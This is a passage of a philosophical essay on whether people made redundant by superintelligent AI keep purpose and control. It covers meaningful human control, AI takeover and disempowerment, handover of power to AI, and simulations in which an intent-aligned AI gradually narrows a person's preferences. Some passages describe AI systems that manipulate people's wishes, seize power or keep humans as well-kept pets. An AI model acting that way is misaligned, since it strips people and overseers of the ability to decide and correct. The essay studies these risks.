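Alexander is more receptive to the idea of zones where utopia is suspended, which he says Bostrom mentions only in passing. A climber who feels that Everest doesn't count without a real risk of death could go to a place where no machine would rescue her. Alexander asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. She might have agreed on a safe word beforehand, but then somebody must decide whether to allow zones without safe words. He extends the idea to a version of Amish country, where people would do heavy farm work and go hungry if the corn failed,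 and to a simulation in which a person lives as Napoleon with little or no memory of utopia.

In such a zone, effort would have an instrumental point again, since a farmer who weeds his corn would eat better than one who does not. On Dietz's view, though, the farmers have only sent Heracles away. A simulated Napoleon has sent him away too, and differs from the farmers mainly in having forgotten it. The zones also require someone with the power to keep the machines out, so they presuppose control.

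Alexander also suggests politics. He points out that however rich people became, they would still have to decide questions such as whether to permit zones without safe words, and that many philosophers have considered politics the most human activity. Bostrom barely discusses it. Unlike golf, politics is supposed to settle something, so it would give people the old kind of purpose only if their decisions took effect. It would become another game if the machines did what they judged best regardless of the vote.

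### Work undone before the worker's eyes

Nobody has studied people in a world where all human effort is redundant, but researchers have studied what people do when a particular task seems pointless. The best-known experiments are in *Man's Search for Meaning: The Case of Legos* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008).

In one experiment, students searched sheets of random letters for places where the letter "s" appeared twice in a row. They earned 55 cents for the first sheet and five cents less for each one after that, and could stop whenever they liked. Some wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. These students completed an average of nine sheets. When the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, students completed an average of 6.8, and when he fed them straight into a shredder, 6.3.

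In the other experiment, forty students built Bionicles, a kind of Lego figure, for a similar falling rate of pay. For half of them, the finished figures stood in a row on the desk. For the rest, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next, and handed the pieces back for reuse. The first group built an average of 10.6 figures each, and the second built 7.2.

Both groups were paid the same, so the drop of about a third in the students' output came from watching their work being undone. But nobody needed the figures left on the desk either. The experiments varied only how visible the pointlessness was, and small differences mattered. Students completed two more sheets when someone glanced at their work. In a solved world, small signs that somebody notices might be enough to keep people going. But the ignored sheets are the closest match to redundant work,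 which survives though nobody required it, and ignoring them reduced output nearly as much as shredding them.

The experiment still only loosely resembles being made redundant by superintelligence. A closer test would seat each student beside a machine that built an identical figure in a second. The students also went back to their degrees, friends and plans after about an hour, so the experiment shows little about a life made up of pointless work.

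### Go and chess

Board games provide longer-running evidence, since machines have outplayed the best people for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess later became more popular. The online chess site Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019 and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best human player, there would be an entity he could not defeat. Evidently, his purpose in playing Go had been to be the best at it.

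Most Go professionals kept playing, and their play improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman AI arrived. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these became more closely associated with good play.

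One would not expect a demoralised profession to play that way. But the study measured moves, not morale, and professionals still had prizes, salaries and audiences to play for. More importantly, on Suits's account, games are the activity we should expect to survive. Nobody ever needed a checkmate for anything outside the game, so a machine that reaches checkmate faster has not taken over any necessary work. An activity that people valued partly for its results would be a harder test.

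### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics became such a test in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes a proof of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. No human has read all of it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", after a famous move AlphaGo played against Lee.

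Many young mathematicians were discouraged even before the Riemann proof. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from almost sixty institutions before the proof. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, gives the numbers. Of the 268 respondents, nearly 70% said they were becoming less willing to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the speed of AI progress was reducing their motivation to do research. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it. About 17% of all respondents nevertheless paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, and DeepTech attributes such spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

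These figures cannot show how much of the discouragement is about purpose. The questionnaire began in one department and spread from there, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Respondents were also competing for scarce jobs. Someone who fears she will never get a permanent post is worried about shallow redundancy, and a solved world would give her an income without the post. But an income would not help if she has lost interest because a machine will prove the theorem first, and she may well have both problems.

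Mathematicians' comments are more revealing when they set jobs aside. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, published a letter from a reader who accepted that AI would not take away the pleasure of understanding, but feared losing the struggle with really difficult questions, "perhaps the most fascinating part of doing research". At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked a panel whether mathematics would still be fun if AI could solve problems, pose questions and explain ideas far better than people could. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026), a recording of the event, Akshay Venkatesh replied that he had met people at graduate school who were much better than he would ever be, and had been happy to spend his life on the subject anyway.

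However, being outclassed is easier to bear than being redundant. Venkatesh's brilliant classmates could not work on everything, so he still had theorems to prove, and he went on to win a Fields Medal. An AI that anybody can copy could work on far more problems at once, and might leave none for people to solve.

Other mathematicians reply that proving theorems was never the ultimate goal. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) lists several goals of the profession, including solving problems, building theories, understanding the world and training the next generation. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could treat solved problems as a rough measure of progress on all of them. AI can separate these goals by producing correct proofs that no one understands. Tao therefore wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for the slow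 work of explaining a proof, connecting it to other results and getting it into textbooks. His rule of thumb is that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

This would give mathematicians plenty to do for now. But Tao assumes only that AI will manage a reasonable fraction of research tasks, and he expects it to get better at exposition. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, based on conversations with more than twenty mathematicians, goes further and quotes a thought experiment from Daniel Litt. Suppose a library held a proof of every theorem and had excellent guides who could find and explain any of them. Litt thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and get to work at once, each trying to understand the answer to their favourite question.

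Litt's library shows how much of mathematics could outlast superhuman AI. The guides can explain a proof, but the visitor still has to follow it, because she wants to understand it herself. Her effort therefore matters, as a golfer's does in a round of golf. At technological maturity, however, a guide could install the understanding directly, and a visitor who wanted only to understand would have no reason to read.

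Alex Kontorovich, another member of the panel, used an analogy that fails at the same point. He tells students that doing their homework with AI is like taking a forklift to the gym to lift the weights. This is good advice as long as people have to lift weights to get strong. Once a pill builds the same muscle, the student needs another reason to lift. Strogatz offered one when he complained about people who defend geometry as exercise for the mind. He said one could play soccer to exercise one's legs, or because it is "the beautiful game".

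## Why being unneeded is not the same as being powerless

Suppose a woman owns a farm and employs a perfect staff. They plough straighter than she could, keep better accounts and service the tractor before it breaks. If she hoed a row herself, someone would have to redo it, so her effort has no instrumental value on the farm. But the staff still do what she tells them, whether that is planting barley instead of wheat or leaving a field for the skylarks.

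Nobody needs her work, yet she seems to be in control. Whether she is depends on what we mean by control, because the word covers several abilities that people usually have or lack together.

### What being in control involves

The most obvious of these abilities is making outcomes follow one's will, which is more than getting what one wants. A person who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get her wish without controlling the sun. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain its definition of control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. The sun would rise whatever anyone wanted, but the staff plant barley because the owner wants it, and would have planted wheat if she had wanted that.

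Chin and colleagues also distinguish whoever sets a goal from whatever carries it out. A farmer who ploughs her own field does both, but their definition of control allows the two to be completely separate. An owner who sets the goals therefore counts as being in control even if staff do all the work.

The will also has to be her own. Suppose the staff prefer barley and talk her into wanting it every spring. The harvest then matches her wishes only because the staff shaped them. A commenter in a 2022 forum thread, *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, describes an extreme case. An AI calculates that it would be very slightly better for a man to sip his water at 10:04:22 than three seconds later, and arranges his surroundings so that he does. The commenter calls this a total loss of control, though not necessarily of agency, since the man still decides to drink. Another commenter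 imagines an AI that could manipulate people but does not want to, like a genie that listens to a wish without influencing it and grants it as the person intended.

Being in control also includes being able to step in and change or stop what is happening. A taxi driver will take his passenger wherever she asks, but if he faints at the wheel she may have no way to stop the car. A train passenger can't choose where the train goes but can pull the emergency cord. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension, instruction and control as separate human capacities. It defines control as the ability to keep or regain command of a situation even when people cannot understand the AI or instruct it in the normal way. By this definition, the emergency cord gives the train passenger a kind of control, while the taxi passenger can only instruct the driver.

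Finally, a person may have recognised authority to decide. A surgeon knows far more about a patient's heart than he does, but if he refuses the operation, she does not operate, because she and everyone else at the hospital accept that the decision is his. A car thief, by contrast, can control the car but has no right to. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* says that people responsible for an AI system should have both the "ability and authority" to bring it back within its moral limits. Authority is especially relevant to people whom machines outperform, because a person can have it without being the most skilled, as the patient does.

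### Having control without using it

The owner might spend the winter in Italy and give no orders. She would still have control if the staff would obey her whenever she rang. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) likewise treats power over other people as an ability that someone can have without exercising it.

The owner in Italy fits Chin and colleagues' description of being in control as "an active state". They call it active to rule out luck, since somebody who gets what she wants by chance was not in control of it. The one acting can be "someone or something", so her staff's work counts. They also require whoever is in control to be able to keep setting and resetting goals, which she can do by telephone.

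Leaving control unused is different from giving it away. In the first essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which AIs gain power through behaviour that neither their users nor their designers intended, so he does not count a voluntary transfer of power. That is a sensible definition of a safety failure, but an owner who signs her farm over to her staff has no more control afterwards than if they had forced her out.

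People in AI safety are now arguing about this kind of transfer. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just denied supporting this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover too, but thinks that the AI companies have no better plan and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. The dispute is about who would give the orders. An AI that did all the work but took orders from people would make them redundant without any handover in Williams's sense.

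### Two accounts of meaningful human control

The most detailed accounts of how people can control machines that act without them come from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners wanted such weapons to remain under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

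They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to the attack, but may have too little information to control it meaningfully. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes a similar point about people who supervise systems that work at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start instead from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help someone may see every reason to go, but his decision-making does not respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapt the theory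 into two conditions that this process must meet.

One condition, called tracking, requires a system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an arms depot, but not if children are there. Her weapon tracks that reason only if it would hold fire with children present and strike otherwise. If her reasons changed, its behaviour would have to change with them. A single successful strike cannot show that the weapon tracks her reasons, because it might have fired whoever was there.

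Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the danger with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It got every picture right by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. An AI could likewise give people what they want for years without tracking their reasons, if it was responding to something else that happened to coincide with what they wanted.

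The other condition, tracing, requires a link from what the system does to at least one human who helped to design or operate it. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a machine's behaviour must lead back to someone who understood what it could do. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applying this even to very intelligent systems that respond well to reasons. Such a system is not under meaningful human control if no human understands and endorses what it does.

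Neither condition requires people to do any of the work or to be good at it. The farm staff meet the tracking condition as long as they would have planted something else if the owner had a reason to want it. They meet the tracing condition if she hired them knowing what they were like and what they could do. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes meaningful human control as something people can have over a system they are not operating.

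But a system could meet the conditions for meaningful human control while most people had no control over it. The reasons it tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, so an AI that governed a country exactly as its makers wished could qualify even if nobody else in the country had any say. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals.

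A system can also track some of a person's reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as an intention to send a particular letter, from more distant ones. The owner's staff might follow her immediate intentions perfectly by bringing her every drink she orders, and so defeat her more distant plan to give up drinking.

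Anthony Aguirre gives a more practical definition in *Control Inversion* (2025), a study for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unsafe superintelligence. He requires five properties, which are easy to picture on the farm:

- **Comprehensibility:** the owner can find out what the staff are doing and why.
- **Goal modification:** she can change what they are working towards.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** she can forbid them to do certain things, such as selling land.
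- **Decision override:** she can reverse a particular decision, such as the choice of barley.
- **Emergency shutdown:** she can make everything stop.

These are mostly abilities to intervene, whereas tracking concerns whether outcomes follow people's reasons when nobody intervenes. Neither tracking nor tracing explicitly requires an off switch, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present them as necessary conditions and don't claim they are sufficient. The five properties also don't settle who should have control, since a dictator's control over the AI that ran his country could have all five.

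The owner could have every ability on Aguirre's list and never use any of them. Comprehensibility is the easiest to lose, because whether she can understand the staff depends partly on how much she knows about farming.

### Three ways to be disempowered

Bales asks what people would lose if AI systems seized power, and distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination, in his usage, means that others have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

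People can be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AIs take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. The people would have no say in most of what happened. Something similar could happen on Earth if an AI brought each person whatever coat or medicine she asked for, but never consulted anyone about how many new minds to create or whether to settle other planets. As Chin and colleagues point out, any claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level.

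Bales also identifies a mistake in the quick argument that if AI gains power, people must lose it. The argument mixes up two meanings of "power". Illegitimate power over someone always disempowers that person, but one party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more as a result, and the patients she cures can do more too. An AI that becomes better than people at everything has gained the power to do things, but not necessarily power over people. Even power over people need not disempower them. Bales takes an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit.

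Redundancy comes closest to incapacitation, because Bales includes the ability to build a meaningful life among the capacities people might lose. If a good life requires purpose, and hardly anything requires people's effort, they have lost part of that capacity. However, this would be the loss of purpose under another name. It would not stop anyone from giving orders, changing them or voting on them.

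### Four cases

Whether anyone needs a person's effort and whether that person has control are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible.

| | Has control | Lacks control |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort needed** | A farmer on her own land | A forced labourer |
| **Effort not needed** | An owner with a perfect staff | A well-kept pet |

The farmer has to plough to eat, and she decides what to plant. The forced labourer may do the same ploughing, but someone else decides what he plants, when he stops and who gets the crop.

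A well-kept dog has food, warmth, medical care and affection, and does nothing useful. It often gets its way, and may choose the route round the park or whine until somebody opens the door. But its owner decides whether it has puppies, where it lives and when the vet puts it down, and can stop indulging it at any time.

People can be unneeded and still have control. Plenty of landowners have lived on inherited land that others farmed better than they could have. People can also be needed and lack control, as millions of forced labourers have been. In 1860 slaveholders in the United States held nearly four million people, and cotton, which enslaved people mostly grew, was the country's leading export. The planters' need for their labour gave the planters a reason to keep them enslaved.

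Bales applies the same reasoning to AI. An AI might want power over people because it could use their labour or because they could threaten it. Once it could do everything better itself and had nothing to fear from them, it would have little reason to control them. They still wouldn't be safe, because it might take the resources they lived on. An AI that had a use for people's work might therefore have more reason to coerce them than one that didn't.

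Bostrom's argument suggests an even closer connection between redundancy and control. His utopians' effort has no instrumental point because AI will do what they ask, so redundancy in his sense already includes some ability to get the outcomes one wants. The dog lacks that ability, so some of its effort still has a point. If its owner refuses it a second dinner, for example, it has a practical reason to steal food. Its effort is unnecessary only in that nobody has a use for its work and it doesn't have to work for its food and shelter.

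The farm owner may keep control only because she can enforce her orders. If her staff refused to obey, she could dismiss them, hire others and call the police. People living with a superintelligence might have no such backing, which is a serious worry about how long they would stay in control. But it doesn't show that redundancy entails powerlessness, because the owner's ability to enforce her orders doesn't depend on her being useful on the farm.

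A misaligned AI that spared people would treat them more like the dog than the owner. People who hope for aligned AI generally imagine themselves in the owner's position, but alignment does not by itself guarantee it. The LessWrong post *separating the control problem from the alignment problem* sets out a different two-by-two table of control against alignment, and suggests that we may have to accept aligned AIs "that we have no real control over". Such AIs would look after people devotedly, and people might live very well as their pets.

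### Hegel's master

The hardest case for separating redundancy from loss of control comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. His *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) describes a struggle between two people, each of whom wants the other to recognise him as independent. One, fearing death, gives in and becomes the other's servant. From then on, the servant works on things for the master to enjoy.

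Hegel argues that the master depends on the servant, even though the master appears to have won and has the servant do everything for him at his command. The recognition the master fought for comes from someone he does not regard as an equal, and he deals with the material world only through the servant's labour. The servant, meanwhile, shapes things by his work and comes to see his own mind in what he has made.

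The master can still order the servant to stop ploughing, and the servant will obey, but the master will then go hungry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations in a similar position, which keep the authority to shut down an AI system but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Dependence therefore weakens people's ability to intervene even when they have authority and the system obeys, because they will hesitate to use an off switch if they cannot accept the consequences.

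Relying on others weakens people's control less when they have alternatives. People in cities rely on farmers for nearly everything they eat, but no single farmer has power over them, because they can buy from someone else. A master who relies on one servant would be much safer with two who did not know each other. Ten thousand copies of the same AI might not offer that safety, since whatever made people want to stop one copy would probably affect the others.

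The master's ignorance is a separate problem from his dependence, and the farm owner would become ignorant too if she stayed idle for long enough. Her authority would suffer least. She would not lose her title to the land just by being idle, although in many legal systems a squatter who occupies land openly for long enough can become its owner.

Outcomes would also keep following her wishes as long as the staff stayed loyal, but she would have fewer and fewer wishes. She can always ask for more barley. But if she hasn't looked at a field for twenty years, she won't know that the staff are exhausting its soil, so she won't ask them to stop. A staff that tracked her more distant reasons would warn her, or would have looked after the soil in the first place, but she would then be relying on their judgement of what she would want if she knew more.

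The idle owner's ability to intervene would weaken fastest. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people responsible for safety need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop or limit the activity. She can still stop the staff by telephoning them, but she no longer knows when to call. She could partly compensate with spending limits or an alarm that goes off when the well runs low, but somebody has to know enough to choose the right limits and alarms.

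The link that tracing requires might remain after the woman who understood the staff dies. If her granddaughter inherits the staff and knows nothing about them, their work still leads back to someone who understood them. That may be enough to establish who was responsible for the arrangement, but the woman who set it up can no longer change the staff's orders.

These abilities weaken because the owner does not use them or does not understand the farm, and neither follows from being unneeded. She could spend her mornings studying the soil without having to plough it. A worker on an assembly line, meanwhile, may be indispensable and have no idea what the factory makes. Redundancy does remove one common reason for learning. A farmer who has to plough learns about her soil whether or not she is curious, but the owner would have to choose to learn about it.

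## When human judgement is redundant too

The farm owner does no farming, but she still decides what the staff will plant. Deciding also takes effort, because she has to find out her options, imagine how each would turn out and work out which she prefers, and she often gets it wrong. If machines can do every other kind of work better than people, they can presumably do this better too.

Suppose her staff can tell what she would want planted if she understood the soil as well as they do and had a month to think about it. They still ring her every spring to ask. If she names the crop they predicted, the call changes nothing. If she names a different one, she has made a mistake by her own standards, and the farm will be worse for it.

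### Deciding as one more kind of work

This is the most direct route from redundancy to loss of control. It can be set out in four premises:

1. For nearly any decision a person faces, AI can tell at least as well as she can which option she would want on reflection, meaning if she knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully.
2. Making the decision herself has a point only if it makes her likelier to get that option.
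3. AI would choose that option if she left the decision to it.
4. Control is a formality if using it has no point.

Therefore, for nearly any decision, the control she keeps is a formality.

Premise (1) extends what Bostrom said about shopping to careers, friendships and laws. Premise (3) assumes a demanding kind of alignment, in which AI aims at what she would want on reflection, not just what she says she wants. The argument doesn't require AI to take anything from her. She may keep all her powers to change or stop what the machines do, and find that using any of those powers is either pointless or harmful.

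Premise (4) is too strong. A safeguard can matter even when it goes unused, and the owner's power to overrule her staff would matter a great deal if they turned against her. People in a solved world would also have to find out whether (1) and (3) were true, and as long as they had doubts, they would have good reason to keep an off switch. But if the owner judges her staff badly, she may overrule them mostly when they are right.

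Premise (2) has a more basic fault, which is that it recognises only one reason for letting people choose.

### Choice as information and choice as authority

A waiter asks a customer what she wants because her answer gives the cooks information they lack. If the cooks could read her mind, the waiter could skip the question and she would enjoy her dinner just as much.

A surgeon asks a patient for his consent for another reason. Even if she knows him well enough to be certain he will agree, she would wrong him by operating without asking, though the operation and its result would be the same. His answer gives her permission, which her knowledge of him cannot do. *The Significance of Choice* (Scanlon, 1986) starts from the point that it can make a crucial moral difference whether an outcome resulted from someone's choice.

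A choice can provide information about which result is right, or it can have authority, meaning that the result is right partly because the person chose it. Many choices do both. We can separate the two by supposing that an AI's prediction of the choice is certain to be correct, then asking whether it would be wrong to act on the prediction without consulting the person. For example, even if a pollster could forecast an election perfectly, it would still be wrong to cancel the vote and install the predicted winner.

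Doctors sometimes act on a prediction of what a patient would agree to, but only when he is unconscious or otherwise unable to answer. The prediction stands in for his consent until he can answer for himself, and then they have to ask him.

Premise (2) is therefore true of choice only as a source of information. A sufficiently good predictor makes that information redundant, but however well a machine predicts, it still needs the patient's permission, so choice as authority is not redundant. How much control people keep as a result depends on what share of decisions are like the patient's rather than the diner's.

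### A meal, a spouse and a constitution

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes a hypothetical system that knows you eat sensibly all day but lose restraint at ten in the evening. It keeps every option on the menu but reorders them so that you are more likely to pick what you would if you were thinking clearly. For a meal, this seems a small loss. Choosing dinner matters mostly because it gets you a dinner you like, and many people are happy to let a friend who knows the restaurant order for the table.

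Even so, suppose a man asks for chips and the system brings him a salad because he will be glad of it tomorrow. He has grounds to complain that he would not have had if the system had guessed before he spoke. So he has some authority even over his dinner, though he might not mind much if he seldom used it. The essay then imagines the same system steering people's choices of investments, medical treatment and careers, where they would mind more.

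The AI might have far more information than a woman choosing a husband. It could consider every unmarried man in the world and find her a much better match than she would ever have met. Parents have arranged marriages with far less information. But the AI can't marry her to him just because it predicts a good match. She has to make the vow herself, and part of what he wants is for her to have chosen him.

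There may also be nothing for the AI to predict. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025), a paper on AI advisers, uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which the options are on a par and no further information would show that one is better. The person has to commit to one of them, and her commitment makes it worth choosing. If two suitors are on a par, then until she decides, there is no fact about which she would want on reflection, so premise (1) fails.

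Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, reaches a similar conclusion about transformative choices, such as having a child. These choices change the person who makes them so much that she can't know beforehand what each option is worth to her, and he argues that AI cannot fill this gap. A superintelligence might be able to forecast quite accurately how content she would be with either man. But she would be content by standards she had picked up from living with him, and she couldn't learn from a forecast of both lives which standards to use now.

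It is unclear how many choices are hard in this sense. People may agonise over a choice only because they lack information, and a superintelligence might show that most choices that feel hard are like this.

A constitution requires even more knowledge than a marriage. An AI could foresee how each draft would work in practice, and might predict the exact vote count in a referendum. If it then brought the draft it expected to win into force without holding the referendum, people would live under the same text, but nobody would have agreed to it. That matters because a constitution binds people who dislike it, and they have more reason to accept it if they had a say in adopting it. Voters have a far stronger claim to be asked than a diner does, even though one vote hardly ever changes the result of a referendum and a diner's order settles what he eats.

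The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The proposal suggests a good future in which the superintelligence holds control and uses it entirely for humanity's sake.

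People may, on reflection, want to govern themselves. If so, a superintelligence that tried to fulfil their wishes by making every decision for them would frustrate those wishes, and it would have to hand some decisions back. If they would rather be governed well by a machine, it could keep control without frustrating them, but it would still be acting on a prediction that they would consent, like a surgeon who operates without asking the patient.

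### When predicting a preference changes it

So far the AI has found out what people want without affecting it. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argue that this is unlikely to last. An AI that succeeds by satisfying people's intentions will do better if those intentions are simple and predictable, so it may learn to make them simpler and more predictable, even if it never seeks power or lies.

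They illustrate this with simulations in which a person chooses among four options 10,000 times. At first, one option always pays 1, and the others pay 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time and 100 a hundredth of the time. All four are worth the same on average, and the person picks at random. An AI that watches and continually estimates each option's value still rates some above others, because lucky and unlucky streaks distort its estimates. Over ten runs, it ranked the option that pays 10 as the best 31% of the time and the option that pays 100 only 18% of the time.

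In the next simulation, which has no AI, random outside influences push the value of each option up or down, and the person keeps choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation slightly raises that option's value. This effect is one two-hundredth as strong as the random influences, yet the person ends up choosing a single option almost every time.

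Rough arithmetic shows how such a small nudge can do this. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically move a value by only about 100 times the size of one push. If the AI adds a nudge 1/200 the size of a push each time, always in the same direction, its 10,000 nudges move the value by 50 times the size of one push. The AI's influence is too small to notice on any one occasion, but over the whole run it becomes comparable to that of all the random pushes combined.

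When the AI knew only the person's original values and could not update them, she still lost her options, but more slowly. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved her options much better.

The person also collected more reward with the AI than without it. Anyone who judged the AI by how well it satisfied her would call it a success, even though she had only one option left that she wanted to choose.

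These simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not that it is likely to. Mitelut and colleagues built in the feedback from recommendation to value, and such a loop tends to end with one winner. Real people get bored, and they listen to each other as well as to machines. Still, the simulations reveal a problem with premise (1). If the AI's predictions help to form the preferences it predicts, it could come to know what people want by making their preferences easier to predict.

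The remedy Mitelut and colleagues propose is to give AI a second objective. As well as seeking people's approval, it would try to preserve their agency, which they measure by adding up the goals a person still has open to her:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

Here each g is a goal, and f measures how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. With a plain sum, a large gain on one goal could make up for the complete loss of another, so the formula includes a penalty for each goal an action damages. The penalty can be large enough that no economic gain would justify the action.

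But they also argue that people are bad at noticing when they lose agency, because they can still feel in control when they no longer are. They conclude that AI systems will increasingly have to make these assessments. Protecting human judgement would then depend on an AI system's estimate of how much of it remained.

### Machines with better morals

Another reason to let AI overrule people is that people often want bad things. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold point out that humans do terrible things to each other and to animals, so a superintelligence that copied human conduct would be dangerous. To be safe, it should be morally better than humans are. But such a machine might discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group, and might do so so skilfully that they never noticed the constraint. Price and Vold ask whether we want life in "a well-curated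 moral zoo".

They accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when countries banned slavery and child labour in factories. This limits the authority of choice. A slaveholder's choice never made slavery right, so an AI that stopped him would be overruling a decision he had no right to make.

Their more immediate example is an AI that allocates a health service's resources more fairly and efficiently than people can, and so takes some discretion away from senior doctors. Doctors have that discretion for their patients' benefit, so they have little claim to keep it if patients do better without it. The public has a better claim to keep control, because somebody must decide how to weigh an extra year for an old patient against an extra year for a young one. The people who pay for the service and depend on it could reasonably insist on deciding that themselves, even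 if the AI's answer were wiser.

### Advice that people can't follow

Suppose AI leaves such decisions to people and only advises them. They keep their authority, but if they can't follow the reasons for the advice, they may do no more than ratify it. Scanlon, in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on a screenful of terms and conditions without reading them. A parliament with a week to approve ten thousand pages of legislation drafted by a superintelligence would be in much the same position.

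People don't have to understand everything they approve. A heart patient cannot follow the details of his surgery, but he can understand that he has a 2% chance of dying during it and that without it he will never climb stairs again. He can weigh the two and refuse for his own reasons. His consent would mean much less if the surgeon also told him how much he ought to care about climbing stairs, and he had no way to tell whether she was right.

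Koralus (2025) argues in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* that people may be overwhelmed by complex decisions without AI's help, but that if they accept it, somebody else may control how their options are presented. Lang hopes to avoid this dilemma with advisers that help each user by her own standards. His adviser would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and recommend whatever would bring the two closer together.

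He describes a user who asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered her. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this is no longer who she is. She may have changed her mind, the adviser may have misunderstood her all along, or she may be making excuses because the food smells good. Holding her to her old values may stop her from changing, but accepting whatever she says will indulge every weakness. Lang proposes that they talk it through, each giving the other reasons. The adviser would demand better reasons for a sudden and drastic change than for a small one, but it could not veto her decision.

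The philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that this is enough. He had already criticised personalised advisers in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), arguing that truth in this area is not systematic, so one cannot safely infer a person's answer to a new question from her answers to old ones. In a remark that Lang quotes, he objects that a personalised system "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang agrees that nobody can delegate such decisions, and says this is why his adviser reasons with the user instead of dictating to her.

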